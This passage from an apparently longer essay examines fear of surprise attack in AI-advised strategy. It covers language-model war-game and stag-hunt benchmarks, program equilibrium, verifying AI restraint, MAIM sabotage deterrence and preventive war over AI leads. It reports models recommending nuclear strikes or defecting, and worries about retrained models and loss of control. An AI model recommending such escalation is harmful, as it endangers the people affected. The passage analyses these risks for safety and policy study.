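This is far below the rate of nuclear use in Payne's games, but a low rate per decision can add up over a game. If each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn, and the turns were independent, at least one side would use one in about 45% of 15-turn games. The scoring, the assigned aggressor and the opponent's moves could explain much of the remaining difference.

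The benchmark's best evidence about fear comes from prompts with an added warning that the state's survival was in danger. Versions that also mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Because these versions contained both the warning and the mention of a strike, either could have caused the increase. A threat to a state's survival also differs from an imminent attack that a first strike might prevent.

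All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, switching between the two for 42% of prompts.

Inconsistency matters to an opponent trying to estimate P. Suppose a model advises a government to strike in one run out of five, and the government asks once and follows the advice. An opponent that knew this would put the chance of attack at 20%, which is twice the attack threshold at h = 0.9. An opponent that had tested the model only once would probably have seen it recommend restraint and concluded that it was safe.

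### Stag hunts compared with prisoner's dilemmas

If fear makes models attack, they should attack even in stag hunts, where greed gives them no reason to. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented stories, including 317 stag hunts and 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The stories were about matters such as autonomous weapons or a corrupted payments ledger. A model advised each side separately, without knowing what it had advised the other. The table gives the share of games in which both sides chose the action that was best for them together.

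| Model | Stag hunts | Prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Average of 15 models | 57% | 47% |

The averages are fairly close, but the patterns behind them are opposite. Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated when cooperation was the best reply to a cooperative partner, and usually didn't when it could gain by defecting. This looks like self-interest with little fear. The same model launched the all-out attack in Payne's tournament, where it had been told in the prompt to expect one.

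The results for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 are harder to explain. Both models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though only the prisoner's dilemma gives a partner a selfish reason to betray them. If they were simply afraid of betrayal, they should have cooperated more in the stag hunt.

The wording of the games may explain this. Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts offer a choice between a safe option and a risky one that has a high payoff if both sides take it. The safe option is usually to stay out of a joint effort, which does the other side no deliberate harm, so a model trained to be cautious might prefer it. In Schelling's game, attacking protects against betrayal, but waiting sounds more cautious. Surprise is also worth less in these stag hunts than in Schelling's game. A side that plays safe while its partner takes the risk does worse than if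 both had played safe, whereas Schelling's attacker does better against a waiting opponent than when both attack.

Cobben and colleagues also found that the presentation of a game mattered a great deal. When they removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models ended in mutual defection about 91% of the time. Chupilkin's prompt was almost as bare, which may have contributed to the high rates of war he found.

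The results for chicken support the distinction between the games. When a prompt described an exchange of messages in which the other side promised to swerve, models often drove straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%. With binding agreements, crashes rose to 38%. Reassurance made the models more aggressive, as the payoffs of chicken would lead us to expect, since a player who thinks the other will swerve does best by driving straight.

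A later version of a language model can behave very differently from an earlier one, so these results don't give a fixed figure for how aggressive language models are. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation in stag hunts was 72% for GPT-4o, 55% for GPT-5.1 and 31% for GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, and Payne expected newer models to replace the ones he tested soon.

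### An experiment that would isolate fear

A cleaner test would give the agents Schelling's own payoffs as numbers, with h below 1, in a game they play only once. The experimenter could set h to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to see whether agents attack more readily as the threshold falls. Setting h to 1.1 would show how the same agents behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

In half of the games, only one side would be able to attack. That side would get 1 by waiting and h by attacking, so it might attack out of spite or misunderstanding but not out of fear. Subtracting its attack rate from the rate when both sides can attack would estimate the effect of fear, much as the one-sided button game did with people.

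The test should also control how likely an attack is, to distinguish fear of an attack from planning for the worst. A computer could play the opponent and attack with a probability the agent knows. The table shows the choices to expect from different motives.

| What drives the agent | Opponent cannot attack | 20% chance of attack, h = 0.1 | 20% chance of attack, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm or defeat the opponent | Attack | Attack | Attack |
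| Highest expected payoff | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| Maximin rule | Wait | Attack | Attack |
| Refusal ever to attack | Wait | Wait | Wait |

A maximin planner would act differently in the middle column from one that weighs the odds. An agent's choice there would show whether a term like GPT-5's "maximin" describes how it chooses, because an agent that followed the rule would attack, while one that only used the word might not.

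Several details of the experiment could distort the result. The word "attack" may make an agent more or less likely to choose that action, so some versions should give the actions neutral names. The order of the actions should also vary, as should the setting, from bare payoffs to a military crisis. Asking for a forecast before the choice might make agents think of danger, so only some of them should have to give one. Copies of one model may reason that they will choose alike, so the experiment should include games between different models.

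The experiment would need many more games than Chupilkin played. An experimenter needs about 200 independent choices in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

An experimenter could use the same design to test for a fear spiral. They would tell one group of agents that an opponent has a 10% chance of attacking, then record the share that attacks. They would give the next group that share as the new chance, and repeat until the share stopped changing. Each group would need a mixture of models, because agents with the same threshold would either all wait or all attack.

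## Ways to remove the reason to strike first

In Schelling's game, whether a side strikes depends on the payoffs, how easily a warning sets off a strike, and how likely the side thinks an attack is. Governments can try to change any of these. A planner who maximises expected payoff may respond to a change in any of them, but a maximin planner ignores likelihood, so it changes its choice only when the worst possible outcome changes.

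### Making surprise less likely to work

Schelling considered what would happen if a strike on a waiting side achieved surprise only with probability Q. A strike that fails to surprise has the same result as if both sides had struck, which is worth 0. On average, attacking a waiting side is then worth Qh instead of h, and being caught costs Qh. If both sides have the same Q, peace holds as long as each side's chance of attacking irrationally, P, satisfies

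P < 1 − Qh.

| Chance of achieving surprise (Q) | Attack threshold, h = 0.9 | Attack threshold, h = 1.5 | Maximin planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | None: always attack | Attack |
| 50% | 55% | 25% | Attack |
| 20% | 82% | 70% | Attack |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | Either |

When h is 1.5 and surprise is certain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the chance of surprise, Q, falls below two-thirds, Qh is less than 1 and the game becomes a stag hunt, so neither side has a reason to attack out of greed. The maximin planner still chooses to attack until Q reaches zero, because even a 1% chance of surprise makes the worst outcome of waiting worse than the worst outcome of attacking.

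A side can gain by limiting its own power to surprise. Suppose that h is 0.9, that sides A and B are both certain to achieve surprise, and that each has a 15% chance of attacking irrationally. That chance is above the 10% threshold, so both attack and get 0. Now suppose that A visibly halves its own chance of achieving surprise. B has less to lose by waiting, so its threshold rises to about 18%. A has less to gain by striking, so its threshold rises to about 38%. Both now wait, and A's expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.67.

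A could also have helped itself by paying for a better alarm for B. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business together until both have one. B has to be able to see the change, since a limit it doesn't know about won't reassure it. B must also not use the better alarm to react to weaker evidence, which was the danger in Schelling's warning-system model.

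### Forces that can survive an attack

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Schelling explained its value by comparing nuclear rivals to gunfighters in the American West. Either man could kill the other, so whoever shot first had an advantage. If both were sure of surviving long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first, and each would have little reason to fear that the other would.

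*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize, V, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the opponent's ability to retaliate, D is the damage that retaliation would do, and I is a fixed loss from acting. If D is 100 and I is 1, a prize of about 12 is enough to justify a strike that has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation. The prize has to be 102 if that chance is 50%, and 910 if it is 10%. Secure retaliation can also restrain a maximin planner.

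Schelling therefore cared more about protecting missiles than cities, because an attacker who cannot destroy the missiles has to expect retaliation. A hidden submarine gives its owner no reason to strike first if its missiles can destroy a city but are too inaccurate to hit a missile silo. He thought that the US Navy had to keep looking for a method of detecting submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one, but that Americans should hope no such method existed. He even doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with invulnerable submarines, because a Soviet government worried about its own forces might strike early.

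Cutting the number of missiles can make a first strike more attractive. In Schelling's example, a side needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at its missiles has a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground.

| Missiles allowed on each side | Survivors if the other side fires its full allowance | Missiles needed to leave fewer than 100 | Missiles a cheat would have to hide |
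|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | Just over 200 | A few |
| 400 | 200 | Just over 800 | About 400 |
| 800 | 400 | Just over 2,400 | About 1,600 |

A treaty that cut both sides to 100 missiles would leave the side that was attacked with only 50, half the number needed to deter an attack. Higher limits also make cheating harder, because a side would have to hide hundreds of missiles to gain a decisive advantage.

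Schelling did not take this as a general argument for arms races, because the example is so simple. It assumes that each missile can destroy only one other. If every missile carried four warheads, a side with 400 missiles could aim four warheads at each of its opponent's 400 and leave about 25 intact. A treaty's effect on the temptation to strike first therefore depends on which weapons it removes as well as how many. Schelling suggested first removing weapons too exposed to survive an attack, since they are of little use to a side that waits.

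### Agreements to be less alert

Rivals might agree to make their warning systems less sensitive. A false alarm on one side endangers the other, but neither side counts that danger when it decides how sensitive to make its own system. Schelling explained the reason for such an agreement with the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who would both be safer if each agreed to wait a little longer before shooting. The agreement is less attractive if there may also be burglars in the building, because each watchman then has somebody else to fear.

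Enforcement is the main difficulty. Inspectors can examine a radar station but not how much evidence an officer will demand during a future alarm. If one side cheats, the other may find out only when a false alarm starts a war, too late to seek compensation. A government may also find it politically difficult to negotiate over the risk that it will attack irrationally, because it would first have to admit that the risk exists.

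Inspectors might be able to confirm that a side has no warning system, but if h were above 1, two sides without warning systems would attack each other. Schelling concluded that governments might have to rely on changes they could see, such as better equipment or forces less able to achieve surprise.

A maximin planner would not make its warning system less sensitive, because it plans as if an attack were certain. On that assumption, it loses h from a missed warning and nothing from a false alarm.

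### Programs that can read each other

Software might make such agreements easier to enforce, because a machine's criteria for launching a strike can be written in code before a crisis begins, and two governments could, in principle, show each other that code.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players choose programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other's code. In Schelling's game, a side could choose a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both sides choose this program, both wait and get 1. If one side switches to a different program, the other attacks and the side that switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even when h is above 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and even if the game is played only once.

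This program also works for a maximin planner. It attacks if the other side uses a different program, so the planner never gets less than 0. Attacking unconditionally guarantees no more than that, so the planner keeps the same guarantee with this program and could also get 1.

Requiring exact copies is fragile, because a one-character difference could cause a war. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates the other program's response to it and then does the same. Occasionally it cooperates without running the simulation, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. In Schelling's game, two of these programs would always wait, even if different programmers had written them. But against an attacker, the program would occasionally wait while the other side struck, so a maximin planner would reject it.

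Both designs assume that the code each side shows is the code that will make the decision. Governments have no neutral referee to run their programs. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a similar problem with proving that a country's AI systems would not help it destroy its rivals' independence. The rivals would need to know how the systems they had inspected would behave, and also that the country had no others in a secret data centre. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably. Even if they could, anyone with access to a model's internal parameters might cheaply retrain it after the inspectors left.

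*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building guarantees into the hardware that runs AI, including one that a state's AI development would not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop. Even perfect proof of which code a machine was running would not rule out an attack by a general who could order one without the machine. Software makes the decision rule easier to write down and show to a rival, but Schelling's enforcement problem remains, because the rival still has to know that nothing outside the software can launch the weapons.

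### Messages and inspection

Cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice or commitment from the sender, can reassure two sides if they already know that both prefer peace and that the risk of an irrational attack is low. A promise to wait is much less reassuring when either side might secretly prefer war.

A maximin planner ignores the promise in either case. A message might lower the planner's estimate of the chance of attack from 60% to 1%, but an attack would still be possible, so waiting would still have the worse worst case.

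Inspection provides stronger evidence than a promise. Schelling distinguished a system that catches the guilty from one that lets the innocent prove their innocence. Suppose h is 0.9, so the threshold is 10%, and a side puts the chance of attack at 20%. If inspectors who would find half of all preparations for an attack find nothing, the estimate falls only to 11%, and the side still has a reason to strike. Now suppose the rival can offer proof that its bombers are on the ground. A peaceful rival could provide it 90% of the time, while an attacker could fake it 10% of the time. Such proof would lower the estimate from 20% to under 3%, but if the rival failed to provide it, the estimate would rise to 69%.

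Governments need to prepare this kind of proof before a crisis. Schelling suggested giving nuclear test ban inspectors more people, transport and communications equipment than routine work required, so that both sides could use the extra capacity in an emergency. Pilots who normally try to avoid enemy radar might need a way to deliberately appear on it, to show that they were turning back.

There may be little time to obtain such proof. A government that expects an attack can put more bombers in the air, where a surprise attack cannot destroy them, but its opponent may wait until they run out of fuel. Schelling thought governments should use those hours to negotiate, and work out beforehand what they would demand and how they would check that the other side had complied. If inspectors could prove that an attack was physically impossible for the next six hours, even a maximin planner could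 wait that long.

Too much inspection can create a reason to strike first by revealing when the other side is vulnerable. Hurricane winds once disabled a large share of America's B-36 bombers when those bombers were its main means of retaliation. It was safer if the Soviet Union knew that such accidents sometimes happened but not exactly when. Schelling pointed out that a country cannot let inspectors continuously track a force that depends on concealment to survive.

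### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

A government may also fear that a rival's progress in AI will give the rival a lasting and decisive lead. This fear is mainly a reason to attack preventively, so proof that the rival is not about to attack does not remove it, and survivable forces may not remove it either.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). In its model, the winner of the race dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has no credible way to retaliate. Even submarines that are safe today might not stay safe. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI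 greatly speeds up research, a rival might find a weakness in these submarines long before the navy could replace them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which aims to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly spoil the training of its AI models or, at the extreme, destroy its data centres.

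The threat of sabotage may itself give states a reason to attack early. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, since the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM depends on keeping such a strike possible. A state that completed its project before anyone sabotaged it might be able to prevent sabotage altogether, so its rivals would have to act before they were sure. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

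Mazarr also doubts the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor information and the possibility of a sudden breakthrough would tempt states to attack early even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want governments to reduce the danger by agreeing on the following:

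- which projects would provoke sabotage, especially any that handed AI research over entirely to AI
- a ladder of responses that starts with milder sabotage
- ways to check each other's data centres

Some proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also say MAIM should not be judged as a threat of retaliation, because it works by preemption. But a rival's project usually poses a later threat rather than an imminent one, so most sabotage under MAIM would be prevention rather than preemption.

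Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would still be tempted to attack if they rejected MAIM, but MAIM might not make them wait longer. A state that cannot tell whether a rival has automated its research is like an officer watching an unreliable radar, and it can wait for better evidence only if it trusts the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, but the dangerous period comes before states accept them.

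The advantage of sabotaging first also depends on whether the victim could retaliate. If a state that lost its data centres could still sabotage the attacker's, it could cancel the attacker's lead, and striking first would gain little. But if the first strike also destroyed the victim's means of retaliating, each side would have a reason to strike before the other did, like the householder and the burglar.

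*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage would probably be temporary, because AI hardware and algorithms will keep improving. A state that could not do enough damage by sabotage might also see few other ways to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

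### The dispute over protecting data centres

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Frelinger and Mueller also want the AI industry to be able to survive an attack (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

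In Schelling's vault, each partner is better off if the other has a padlock. Protecting a data centre likewise reduces what a rival can gain from a sudden attack. But if the rival expects the project there to ruin it, the protection may also remove its last chance to stop the project, and so give it a reason to attack before the protection is finished.

Mazarr thinks this danger is small because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country becomes dominant. He accepts that a decisive threshold would change the situation, and that leaders might act because they believe in one even if it doesn't exist. Protection is therefore safer the longer a lead takes to become decisive, and the more confident both governments are that it will take a long time.

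### Promises from a state that expects to win

A country that is ahead in AI could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use its lead to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise credible. The risk to its reputation may deter the United States from breaking its word today, but might matter little once it dominated everyone else. Its leaders might also mean the promise now but change their minds, or leave office, before the time came to keep it.

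A deposit that a leading state forfeits if it attacks is more useful than a large sacrifice made in advance, which doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any leading state, and that an aggressive one would gain another 40 by dominating its rivals later. If the rivals ask for a sacrifice worth 20, only the aggressive state has a reason to make it, because it stands to gain 50 and a restrained state only 10. A deposit of 50 outweighs the 40 that an aggressive state would gain by breaking its promise, and a restrained state loses nothing in the end.

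Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But losing them might not deter a state that AI had made vastly richer, and the United States might be able to retake them by force. The idea is also far outside normal policy. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would change the payoffs directly, but engineers would have to find a reliable way for them to detect aggression.

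The rival doesn't have to fully trust a promise by the United States not to abuse a decisive lead, especially if it doubts that the United States will gain one. Suppose the rival rates the harm from domination at 100, and the harm from a preventive war that would end the danger at 10. It then has a reason to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead, it has to believe that the chance of abuse is below 10% to hold off. But if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that such a lead is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, it can wait as long as it puts the chance of abuse below about 67%.

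These doubts make no difference to a maximin planner, which would compare domination with the worst result of a preventive war. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that result is nuclear war, so the planner would attack only if it ranked domination as even worse. The rival's nuclear forces could therefore still restrain it for as long as they remained secure.

### Whether governments would fight over AI

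Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. States may be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and cyberattacks might not be enough. The two leading countries, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

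Some of these reasons could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The most likely war might also begin over something else, such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

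They do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They recommend that the United States share methods for keeping AI under control, even without a treaty, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
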